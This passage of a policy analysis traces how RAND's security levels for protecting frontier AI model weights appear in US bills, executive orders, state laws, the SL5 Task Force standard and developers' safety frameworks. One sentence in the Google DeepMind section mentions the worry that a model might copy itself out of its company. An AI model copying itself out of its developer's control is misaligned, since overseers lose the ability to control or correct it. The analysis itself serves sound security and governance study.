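| NIST, second draft | January 2025 | Cited reference | Security matched to expected attackers, up to states for cyber risks |
| UK code (DSIT) | January 2025 | None known | Baseline provisions for all AI systems |
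| Guide to the UK code (Sotiropoulos) | January 2025 | None in its main reference list | Example measures for each provision |
| ETSI Technical Specification 104 223 | April 2025 | None known | The UK code's baseline as a technical specification |
| *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025 and February 2026 | At most a cited reference | A review of evidence, without policy recommendations |

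## RAND's levels in US policy documents and laws

In the United States, RAND's levels appear most clearly in proposals for how the government could secure AI, most of them by RAND or people close to its work. Presidents and Congress have mostly dealt with model weights in other ways, such as reporting duties and export controls. A 2025 House bill comes close to RAND's vocabulary, since it would have the National Security Agency (NSA) identify "security levels" that a company could not reach without substantial government help.

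### Reporting duties and a study of open weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful models to report who owned and held the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. RAND published its final report seven months later, so the order could not have used the finished levels. Because this was only a reporting requirement, a company with weak security could comply by describing that security truthfully. RAND's levels would have made the companies' reports easier to compare.

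Elsewhere in the order, the White House told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own criteria, the order defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a sufficiently powerful cluster. A regulator could use a compute threshold as a rough guide to how capable a model is, and therefore how much protection it needs, and use RAND's levels to describe that protection. RAND researchers later proposed combining the two in this way.

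President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The order had also called for a study of models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the study in July 2024, two months after RAND's report. The study's background chapter does not mention RAND, which is unsurprising because published weights do not need protection from theft.

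NTIA's method for assessing the risk of publishing a model's weights also works for theft. It counts only the "marginal" risk, meaning the risk beyond what closed models, other technologies and already published models pose. The EU Code exempts models weaker than a downloadable one for much the same reason. NTIA also points out that evidence of a model's risks may emerge only after its release. Developers similarly have to build security before they know exactly what the finished model can do.

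Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 focused more on espionage. It counts model weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would make a model much cheaper to reproduce or use, and it directs agencies to identify how foreign actors might compromise the AI supply chain. Foreign intelligence services belong to RAND's two highest attacker classes, but mentioning them is not evidence that the memorandum borrowed from RAND, since any text about espionage would do so.

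### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on model weights.

Export controls and security levels address different ways for weights to leave a company. Export controls cover deliberate transfers, so a developer could break them by sending restricted weights to a foreign subsidiary without a licence, even if the subsidiary is well guarded. Security levels address theft, and a developer that obeys export rules could still have its weights stolen from a server in California. A government worried about foreign states would want to prevent both, but a licence requirement does little to stop theft.

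In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

### The Trump administration's approach

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a passage on the government's responsibility to protect the AI systems it relies on against "spurious or malicious inputs" (quoted in Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*). This passage concerns tampering, which RAND's 2024 levels don't rate. The plan also calls for data centres for military and intelligence work that could resist attacks by the most capable states. That aim is close to SL5, although a defence official could easily have set it without reading RAND's report.

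The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insider threats and theft. The department can enforce the framework through its contracts, so developers that sell nothing to the military are largely unaffected, even if their weights would be valuable to a foreign government.

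Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review their most advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House had become more worried about security after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Defense One (2026) reports that the NSA decides which models the order covers and the Commerce Department helps develop classified tests for them.

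The order focuses much more on what models can do than on who could steal them. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* criticises it for ordering no concrete measures to strengthen the security of AI itself. The Congressional Research Service describes it as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing formal licensing.

The review could create a new security problem. According to *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, the government had yet to settle how it would handle model weights and who would receive the material. Suppose Tarn, the careful company from the earlier examples, protects its weights at SL4 and sends a copy to an agency whose servers would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. The intelligence service can target the agency's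 copy, so Tarn's model is only as secure as a model at SL3. Tarn could avoid this by letting officials test the model through an interface on its own servers. If the government does need copies, the terms of the review would be an obvious place to specify a RAND level, which should bind the agency as well as the company.

### The bills for an NSA playbook

On 11 June 2025, four House members from both parties introduced U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), whose wording comes close to RAND's. The bill would require the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, also titled *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, describes the potential thieves as nation-states and "other highly resourced actors".

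The bill covers AI systems that have critical capabilities and whose theft would gravely threaten national security. These capabilities include matching or exceeding human experts in biological weapons, hacking or AI research. The NSA would have to identify weak points in AI companies and data centres, and the components and information that would help a thief develop such systems. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, these include models, training insights and engineering data. The bill therefore covers more than RAND's 2024 levels do.

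The NSA's list also includes the "security levels, if any" that would require substantial involvement by the US government. This matches RAND more specifically than the usual calls for access controls and staff vetting do. The drafters may well have had SL5 in mind, since RAND also expected companies to need the government's help to reach it. But they did not number the levels or tie them to classes of attacker, and "security level" is an ordinary phrase in government. At most, they probably borrowed the idea from RAND without naming it.

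The words "if any" also allow the NSA to conclude that companies need no help. If it concluded that they do need help, it would probably have to say which attackers they can't stop, and RAND's operational capacities would be a convenient way to describe those attackers.

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in November 2025, FedScoop reported. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have to recommend strategies on subjects including personnel vetting, network access controls and counterintelligence. RAND recommends all three, but so do many security guides.

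Neither bill would require developers to improve their security. Under the House bill, companies would receive an unclassified version of the playbook with best practices, and the NSA would consult them through interviews, roundtables and facility visits. AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, classifies the Senate bill as applying primarily to the government.

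Congress had not enacted the House bill by 20 January 2026 or the Senate bill by 11 February 2026, the dates AGORA collected its copies. Congress often includes small bills in larger ones, so a playbook requirement could become law even if neither bill passes on its own.

### State laws that make companies keep their promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The clause covers both insiders and outsiders, as RAND's OC3 does, but doesn't specify how capable either might be, so an internal party could be a careless intern or an agent of a foreign intelligence service.

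SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it. If the developer commits to the SL3 goal in its framework, SB 53 can make that commitment legally binding, even though the legislature did not choose the level. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

California's law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague about their security. A developer that promises to "stop criminal syndicates and insiders" takes on more legal risk than one that promises "industry-leading security", because the second promise is much harder to break. Publishing a precise security level may still help a company win customers or satisfy the EU's AI Office.

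The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 described the attackers slightly more fully. It would have required large developers to describe reasonable protections that reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". Like NIST's similar phrase, this doesn't specify whether a company needs SL3 or SL4. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that bring it closer to California's law.

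### How RAND would write the levels into a compliance regime

Mitch and colleagues set out what a binding American system for AI security might look like. They compared seven existing regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and card payments, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then designed three regimes and described voluntary cooperation as a fourth option.

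| Proposal | Who has to comply | Use of RAND's levels | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | Developers of high-risk general-purpose models | Listed controls at about SL3; required outcomes at SL3 and SL4 | Fines, a halt to training or release, public disclosure |
| Authorisation for federal use (SecureAI) | Developers whose models federal agencies use | SL1 to SL3, SL4 or SL5, depending on the data | Loss of authorisation |
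| Industry certification (FASSO) | Developers that choose to join | RAND's report as one source for the controls | Loss of certification, public disclosure |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | No required level | None |

SAFE-AI would need an act of Congress. It lists controls for ordinary protections, similar to RAND's benchmark, and for the harder ones it sets outcomes that a developer can reach in its own way, similar to RAND's goal. The EU's drafters had tried each approach in turn.

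A new institute within the Commerce Department would sort developers by the computing power they used in training. All developers would have to meet the listed controls. Those above 10^26 operations would also have to meet the outcomes, and government hackers would test their defences. Those between 10^23 and 10^26 would need a yearly audit. Those below 10^23 could certify themselves but would still have to register their models.

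The lowest tier looks too strict. Mitch and colleagues suggest in a note that the listed controls could roughly match SL3, so developers of low-risk models would need many of the same protections as a frontier company. The two dozen security staff in RAND's SL3 benchmark are more than many small developers employ in total. Controls that strict would conflict with the study's principle that requirements should be proportionate to a company's risk and resources. SL1 or SL2 would make more sense for these models.

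One outcome the study suggests as a requirement is to "prevent sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing, stealing or tampering with weights. That wording could include the top-priority operations that define SL5, but the accompanying note sets only SL3 and SL4 as targets. A developer could therefore meet the level in the note and still break the rule as worded. A legislature that adopted the idea would do better to name the attacker class.

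The institute could also inspect sites and interview staff, which would tell it more about weight security than the EU's AI Office is likely to learn from documents. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million for each day the problem continued, up to a limit such as 2% of annual revenue. Velm, the invented company that does as little as the rules allow, would reach its $40 million limit after six days if its annual revenue were $2 billion. The fine would then stop growing, so the institute would have to threaten to halt Velm's training or releases to give it a reason to hurry.

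Under SecureAI, the White House budget office would change federal purchasing policy, and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, would add a branch for AI. This would not need a new statute. Developers would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3 to work with personnel or financial data, SL4 for law enforcement or critical infrastructure data, and SL5 for secret intelligence or military data.

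This would be the most direct use of RAND's levels in American policy, but the levels fit the tiers imperfectly. The tiers depend on how badly a tampered model could harm the government, whereas RAND's 2024 levels rate protection against theft. Many measures help against both tampering and theft, but someone who can't copy the weights may still be able to corrupt the training data. "SL1 to SL3" is also too wide for a single tier, because it could mean a defence against hobbyists or against organised criminals.

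RAND considered SL5, the top tier, out of reach in 2024, so a strict rule would at first exclude every developer from the government's most sensitive work. Agencies have meanwhile been buying access to frontier models through approved cloud services, and Mitch and colleagues note that developers can sell access this way without applying the full set of security controls to their own development environments. The government would have to phase in the top tier or accept weaker security for some years.

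Mitch and colleagues expect legislation to bring the most security but also the heaviest burden. A purchasing rule would be quicker to introduce, but if it were too strict, developers could give up government contracts. They don't recommend one option over the others, saying the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers believe AI to be. If the worry is that a foreign state will steal a model and use it against the public, a purchasing rule is a poor substitute for legislation, because the most dangerous model may belong to a company with no federal customers.

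### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, asks the government to help build security measures before deciding whether to require them. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate his proposed two-to-three-year sprint, in which agencies would develop tools that companies could use if a model became important enough.

Some of the work would suit agencies that already have the expertise. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Security agencies would help companies screen staff. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using previously unknown software flaws, break-ins and the credentials of simulated rogue employees. A private testing company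 can't legally or practically imitate all the methods of a hostile state, so these exercises could provide better evidence about SL4 and SL5 than any test a developer can buy.

The most expensive part is a data centre secure enough for SL5. Nevo says no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's highest-priority operations. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. If these worked, the Defense or Energy Department would lead the building of full-scale centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the centres and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the national laboratories.

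Nevo argues that the market won't pay for this, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and must keep up with competitors. He also says that creating the option would not alone slow AI development. This is plausible for research and pilot projects, but less so for the security itself, because engineers who build it can't do other work at the same time and a model in a sealed facility is harder to use. His stronger point is that such a facility takes years to build, so a government that waits until a model clearly needs SL5 will be too late.

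### Turning an SL5 measure into a federal control

Agencies and contractors are more likely to adopt a requirement if it fits the catalogues they already use. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, therefore wrote its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the federal government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the text of an existing control, fills in some of the blanks that NIST left for each organisation, and adds guidance for a particular use. An organisation that already follows SP 800-53 can see what SL5 would add.

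The first version, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and specialised chips. The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

One of its controls, SC-7(10), shows how much changes between RAND's aim and a requirement that an engineer could implement.

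| Stage | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL5 goal | A system that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states | How to show that it would |
| RAND's measure, from SL4 up | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights | The rate for a given model |
| NIST's control SC-7(10) | "Prevent the exfiltration of information" and conduct exfiltration tests | The method and the frequency of tests |
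| The SL5 overlay | A hardware limit on everything leaving a "Weight Enclave", low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales" | The rate, the time scale and the frequency of tests |

A Weight Enclave is an isolated part of the network, within one facility, for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls every computer inside and nobody notices the attack.

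Suppose Tarn wants the theft of its one-terabyte model to take at least ten years. The enclave can then send out at most about 3.2 kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of plain text. Ten copies of the model, each writing 50 words a second, would reach that limit. Tarn couldn't run a popular chatbot from the enclave, but it could run a small group of AI researchers whose results are short. The task force has this second use in mind, since its main example is a company close to automating its AI research. It suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and by combining results before they leave.

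According to the standard, the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. Tarn also has to consider all its enclaves together. If it has ten, each with a full copy of the model and the same limit, a state that got into all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have them all in one year instead of ten.

Training is harder to do under the standard because companies increasingly spread it over several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Enclaves can't connect to each other over a network, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The task force gives the speculative example of carrying updates between sites once a day, but acknowledges that this kind of training may be infeasible.

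The overlay makes NIST's control much more specific about the method, but an auditor would still struggle to fail a company over its bandwidth limit or testing frequency. The task force lists the exact bandwidth limits among its open questions and does not fill in NIST's blank for how often to test. A company could set a high limit and test it every five years without contradicting the control's wording. A regulator that adopted SC-7(10) would need to add a minimum time for stealing a model, which would suit models of different sizes better than a fixed bandwidth limit.

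### Why an agency could not simply adopt the standard

The task force uses "SL5" more broadly than RAND does. Its standard also protects AI research, the data going into models and the answers coming out of them, and it covers sabotage as well as theft. A document that requires "SL5" therefore has to specify which definition it uses.

Several parts of the standard also depend on the government. The standard adapts the rules for the secure rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, but the company's security chief or a site manager would certify the building. The task force questions whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It has the same doubt about staff vetting, because a private company can't carry out a government security clearance. The best encryption devices are also available only to the government and its contractors.

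The task force says it developed the standard with AI companies and "government partners". It thanks security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, among others, but cautions that the people listed do not necessarily endorse the standard. No federal agency is known to have adopted it. To do so, an agency would first have to supply the missing numbers and most of the ordinary controls, which the task force has left for later versions.

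## Whether official use of the levels changed developers' safety frameworks

Developers' published safety frameworks show little sign of influence from official use of RAND's levels. Google DeepMind is the only large developer known to tie its security to numbered RAND levels. When drafts of the EU Code required SL3, Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for models open to dangerous misuse. The best evidence of official influence is from April 2026, when Google DeepMind strengthened that level in ways that match the final EU Code, which had already dropped RAND's levels.

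METR, not a government, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies usually include securing model weights as a safeguard, so any effect of an official preference for SL3 should be visible in them.

### A test for influence

The evidence would show that an official text changed a developer's framework if the developer made the change after officials published the text, used new wording that matches the text (ideally in a detail that RAND's report lacks), and credited the text in a changelog or public statement, and if no simpler explanation accounted for the change equally well.

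Suppose Tarn, the careful company from the earlier examples, promised "strong protection" for its weights in November 2024 and "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" in April 2025. This would suggest that the third EU draft influenced Tarn, because the change came after that draft and the words "or equivalent" come from it, not from RAND. If Tarn had written only that it was aiming for SL3, it could have taken the level directly from RAND's report.

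If a developer said that official use of the levels led it to change its framework, that would nearly settle the question. The absence of such a statement proves much less, because companies often revise their frameworks without giving reasons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from SaferAI criticise xAI and Google DeepMind for doing this in 2025.

Evidence that the EU text influenced a developer's safety framework would also differ by date. A developer that followed the drafts between 19 December 2024 and 10 July 2025 would have promised SL3. The final Code does not set a level, so a developer that followed it would plan for the two kinds of attacker in its minimum Security Goal, well-funded criminals and insiders, or adopt a measure that appears in the Code but not in RAND's report.

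### Before the second draft named SL3

By December 2024, RAND's report had been public for seven months, and the experts RAND interviewed for it had included some developers' staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, the month RAND's report came out. Anthropic's October 2024 policy cited the report as guidance on securing weights but did not commit the company to a level.

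The companies knew about the RAND levels before any regulator used them, so a mention of RAND in a later framework is weak evidence of official influence.

Developers also influenced the EU Code. It requires every Signatory to write a safety framework, a kind of document that companies had been publishing for more than a year before the Code's first draft, so the drafters took the form from industry. They did not explain where they got the idea of requiring SL3, but RAND's report alone could have supplied it.

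### A template that followed the EU drafts

METR's sample frameworks are a clear example of the EU Code's influence. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template that any developer can copy, written as if by an imaginary AI company. METR says the first version draws mainly on the third draft of the Code. After the EU published the final Code, METR rewrote the template to match it, in a version dated 13 August 2025.

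| | Template for the third draft | Template for the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | At least the RAND SL3 security goal | A security goal that the company sets, specifying the attackers |
| SL4 | Required when the company reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | Named with SL3 as an example of industry best practice |
| Models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks | SL3 | SL3 |
| Models that help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons | SL3 | SL3 |
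| Models that greatly speed up AI research | SL4 or above | SL3 "or higher" |
| Exemption | None for models weaker than a downloadable one | Models weaker than a downloadable one |

The template meets all four conditions. METR changed it after the official texts came out, reused their wording, including the rule on OC4 attackers, and credited them. The official texts are enough to explain the new general promise.

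The entries for particular capabilities are harder to explain. The final Code does not require SL3 for any of them, but METR kept it for cyberattacks and weapons, apparently because it still considered SL3 a reasonable target. It warned developers that the Code does not prescribe these entries. METR also lowered the level for AI research, even though the third draft had not tied SL4 to that capability. It may have done so because SL4 was not yet achievable. In both versions, METR cautions that nobody has yet developed the security measures for SL4 and above.

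In November 2025, METR issued another version of its template, with a key showing which passages come from the EU Code, from California's SB 53, or from neither. Official influence would be easy to trace if developers marked their own frameworks this way. METR also added a disclaimer that the template does not represent what it would recommend if there were no regulation. The template is therefore good evidence of what the EU asked for but weaker evidence of what companies would do. No large developer is known to have copied the template's promise of SL3.

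### Google DeepMind in February 2025

Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, less than seven weeks after the second EU draft. The versions before the current one recommended SL2 for dangerous misuse capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. There were only three of these versions, so the company was recommending SL2 by February 2025 at the latest.

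The EU draft came out early enough that it could have influenced Google's framework, but the security level Google recommended makes that less likely. The draft called for SL3 from every Signatory, and a company that had rewritten its framework to comply would not have recommended SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons. Seven weeks is also a short time to redesign a policy that affects research, security and legal staff at a company as large as Google.

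Another, simpler explanation for the date is that leading developers had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. xAI also issued a first version in February 2025.

Google DeepMind and the EU drafters also both prefer RAND's goals to its benchmarks. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) specifies that the company means "the security goals and principles in the RAND framework, rather than the benchmarks". The EU drafters moved from the benchmark to the goal in March 2025. Google DeepMind justifies its choice by quoting RAND's caveats about the benchmarks. Either side could have reached this conclusion by reading RAND's report carefully, without copying the other.

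Google DeepMind applies RAND's levels to AI research capabilities, where one worry is that a model might copy itself out of the company. It acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for this case, but calls it "the most useful reference in this area". By its own account, then, the company uses the levels because they are useful, regardless of the EU's view of them. The evidence for February 2025 suggests that the company and the EU both drew on RAND's report, and that the timing was a coincidence.

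### From SL2 to "Security Level 2+"

The wording of the later versions looks closer to that of EU regulation. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code. SaferAI compared it with version 2.0 and found that the company had replaced a list of things to monitor after a model's release with "post-market monitoring", a standard term in EU product regulation that the Code also uses. SaferAI also quotes the phrase "model independent information" from version 3.0, and METR's Code-based template uses almost the same unusual wording.

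These borrowed terms concern risk management in general. The Future of Life Institute found that version 3.0 still referred to RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4 for security. SL2 would be an odd choice for a company following the Code's security chapter closely, because it falls short of the Code's minimum Security Goal.

Google DeepMind closed this gap in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. It replaced SL2 with a level of its own, "Security Level 2+", which takes RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Those are the two kinds of attacker in the Code's minimum Security Goal. The company's examples of the extra measures include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries.

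Two details point to the Code specifically. One is checking training data for signs of tampering, which is among the Code's measures but has no real counterpart in RAND's report. The other is Google DeepMind's phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which is almost certainly not a coincidence, because the Code gives exactly that name to one of its groups of security measures.

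The change therefore meets the conditions on date and wording, but does not clearly meet the one on credit. The company lists the work that informed its framework in a note, which names the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, METR, policies by Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The UK paper is the only government source listed, and it predates RAND's final levels. The sections that set out the company's security levels do not mention the EU Code.

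Concern about insiders is another plausible explanation for the new level. The GovAI post notes that people increasingly see insiders as a serious risk for frontier companies, and a company worried about them would find SL2 inadequate without any prompting from the EU. But this does not explain why the framework uses the Code's distinctive phrase. Most likely, Google DeepMind had several reasons to strengthen SL2, and the people who rewrote the framework consulted the Code.

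### How much Google DeepMind promises

The table shows the level that Google DeepMind recommends for each dangerous capability, and how it explains the choice.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with few or moderate resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal like an OC3 group |
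| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Well-resourced states might want it, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Manipulate people systematically in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | SL3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models, but would lack the surrounding systems and workflows |
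| Fully automate the work of AI research teams | SL4, across the whole field | A thief could quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities |

The reasoning about weapons is weak because it assumes that whoever steals the weights will also be the one who uses them. A criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell them or accidentally publish them, and a terrorist group that could never have broken into Google would then have the model.

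Comparing Google DeepMind's reasoning about cyberattacks with NIST's also helps to test for American influence. In its second draft, NIST suggested that models with dangerous hacking abilities might need protection even against states. Google DeepMind considered the same threat and decided that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. The company's view of biological weapons is closer to NIST's, because both relate the security a model needs to the abilities of likely misusers. But this is a natural way to think about the problem, and nothing in the wording suggests that the company took it from NIST.

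SL2+ addresses roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, but Google DeepMind presents it as weaker than SL3. Moving from SL2+ to SL3 may require further measures to prevent any one person from reaching the weights alone, to harden infrastructure and to stop data from leaving. Without those measures, a criminal syndicate could still steal the weights from a system "designed to address" that risk. The Code requires security that meets the Security Goal, so a Signatory that relied on SL2+ would have to show that its measures met that goal.

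The security levels in Google DeepMind's framework are recommendations, although the GovAI post describes version 3.1 as committing to a higher standard. The company can also judge a model's security "adequate" on other grounds, such as matching what other companies apply to similar models. It says its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels, but outsiders cannot check this.

The effect of a security level also depends on the threshold that triggers it. In version 2.0, the company gave progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of its threshold for accelerating AI research. SaferAI found that version 3.0 dropped these figures and referred only to "historical rates". Such a change can give the company more freedom to decide when the recommended security level applies, even if the level itself stays the same.

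Google DeepMind's condition for SL4 is that the level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", because one company's security does little for society if thieves can steal equally dangerous models from its competitors. This is an argument for a common rule, and the third EU draft contained one in its provision on SL4. The final Code gives Google DeepMind no assurance that its competitors will match its security.

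### The other developers

Nine developers' frameworks are compared below. "None known" in the RAND column means that no reference to a RAND level is known.

| Developer | Version compared | RAND reference | Security promised | Link to the EU Code or California's law | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Levels used as goals | SL2+, SL3 or SL4, as recommendations | Signed the Code; wording that matches it | Stronger on misuse |
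| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025; rewritten February 2026 | Report cited as guidance | Own "ASL-3" standard, in version 2.2 | Signed the Code; separate compliance framework | No longer promises to pause on its own |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | None known | Detailed controls for "High" capability, not for "Critical" | Signed the Code; separate compliance framework | Unclear |
| Meta | 1.1, July 2025 | None known | Access to the most dangerous models only for a few experts | None known; did not sign | Unclear |
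| xAI | August 2025 | None known | "Appropriate information security standards" | Signed the chapter on security | Weaker on outside checks |
| Microsoft | Assessed in 2025 | None known | Specific measures for high-risk models | Signed the Code | None known |
| Amazon | Assessed in 2025 | None known | Named encryption standards and other infrastructure | Signed the Code | None known |
| Mistral | None public in 2025 | – | – | Signed the Code | – |
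| G42 | Assessed in 2025 | None known | Theft "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups, at a high tier | None known | None known |

Any effect of the EU drafts on developers' frameworks was most likely to appear in the spring of 2025. The third draft, which included an SL3 minimum and a rule on SL4, was the current draft from 11 March to 10 July. OpenAI published a new framework on 15 April and Anthropic on 14 May, but neither company is known to have promised SL3.

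OpenAI listed controls for models with "High" capability but did not state what would be sufficient, so SaferAI gave it the lowest score of any company for defining how secure a model has to be. Nothing in OpenAI's framework showed that it expected the EU to hold it to SL3 within months.

Anthropic's version is closer to RAND's approach. Its security standard for more dangerous models, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is part of Anthropic's own scale and is separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. The Future of Life Institute found that ASL-3 clearly defines which attackers are within its scope. The final Code required something similar of every Signatory, but it appeared two months after Anthropic's version, so it cannot have been the cause. The Code's drafters may have learned from Anthropic, or both may have followed the usual practice of defining the attackers first.

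In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its promise to pause development unilaterally. Unlike many revisions, this one came with a long public explanation. The change is hard to attribute to the EU because it runs against the Code, which allows a Signatory to develop a model only if the risks are acceptable, regardless of what its competitors do. The rewrite is closer to Google DeepMind's condition on SL4, since both companies are reluctant to take on the burden of safety measures alone.

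xAI, which signed the chapter on safety and security, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that signing makes a framework stricter. In August 2025, the month after the final Code, it published a revised framework in which, as SaferAI found, it had changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. On security it wrote only that it had implemented appropriate standards, without giving details.

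Meta published version 1.1 of its framework four days after the final Code was released, which is too soon for a considered response, and then declined to sign the Code. Amazon and Microsoft describe concrete security measures, but both are large cloud companies with long experience of protecting customer data, so AI policy isn't needed to explain details such as Amazon's references to particular encryption standards.

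Mistral signed the Code, but according to SaferAI it was one of six companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. As a Signatory, it has to give the AI Office a framework, so official influence on Mistral could be strong without the public seeing it. This applies to a lesser extent to every Signatory, because the most detailed promises may be in documents that only the AI Office receives.

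### Separate documents for regulators

According to the GovAI post, Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate frameworks, in addition to their safety frameworks, to meet their duties under California's SB 53 and the EU rules. SaferAI reports that Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025. Google DeepMind does not appear to have written a separate framework.

Companies wrote these documents in response to regulation, so the documents are direct evidence that regulation changed what companies publish. They are not evidence about the effect of RAND's levels, because neither the final Code nor SB 53 requires companies to meet one.

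Separate documents also make the main frameworks less useful for measuring official influence. If Anthropic puts what the law requires into its compliance framework, it can leave its older policy unchanged or weaken it without breaking any rule. SaferAI assessed the older policy because it was more comprehensive. A reader who wants to know what Anthropic would be held to might start with the compliance framework instead.

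The GovAI post argues that separate documents are unnecessary. A single document lets outsiders compare a company's voluntary ambitions with its legal duties, but once a framework serves as a legal document, lawyers have a reason to soften its wording throughout.

### What two outside assessments found on security

SaferAI's researchers assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit when a company said it "may" do something than when it said it "will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Overall results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

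Two of the study's criteria correspond roughly to RAND's distinction between goals and benchmarks. One is how clearly a company defines the security it needs at each level of danger, and the other is how precisely it describes its security measures.

| Company | Clarity of the security target | Precision of the security measures |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Not singled out |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Not singled out |
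| Meta | 75% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 40% |
| Amazon | Not singled out | 74% |
| Microsoft | Not singled out | 49% |
| Anthropic | No target for its next level, ASL-4 | 40% |
| xAI | Not singled out | 0% |

Meta is fairly clear about what it wants to achieve but not about how, while OpenAI is fairly clear about its measures but not about what they should achieve. The second draft of the EU Code would have required every Signatory to state both a target and a list of measures, so companies that followed it would probably have scored well on both criteria.

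SaferAI also looked for quantitative security targets, and only two of the twelve companies scored above zero. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it referred to RAND's levels and linked them to capability thresholds. At most one other company can have received credit for doing the same. After two EU drafts that named SL3, almost no company had put a level in its framework, which is the most direct evidence that the drafts did not spread the use of RAND's levels.

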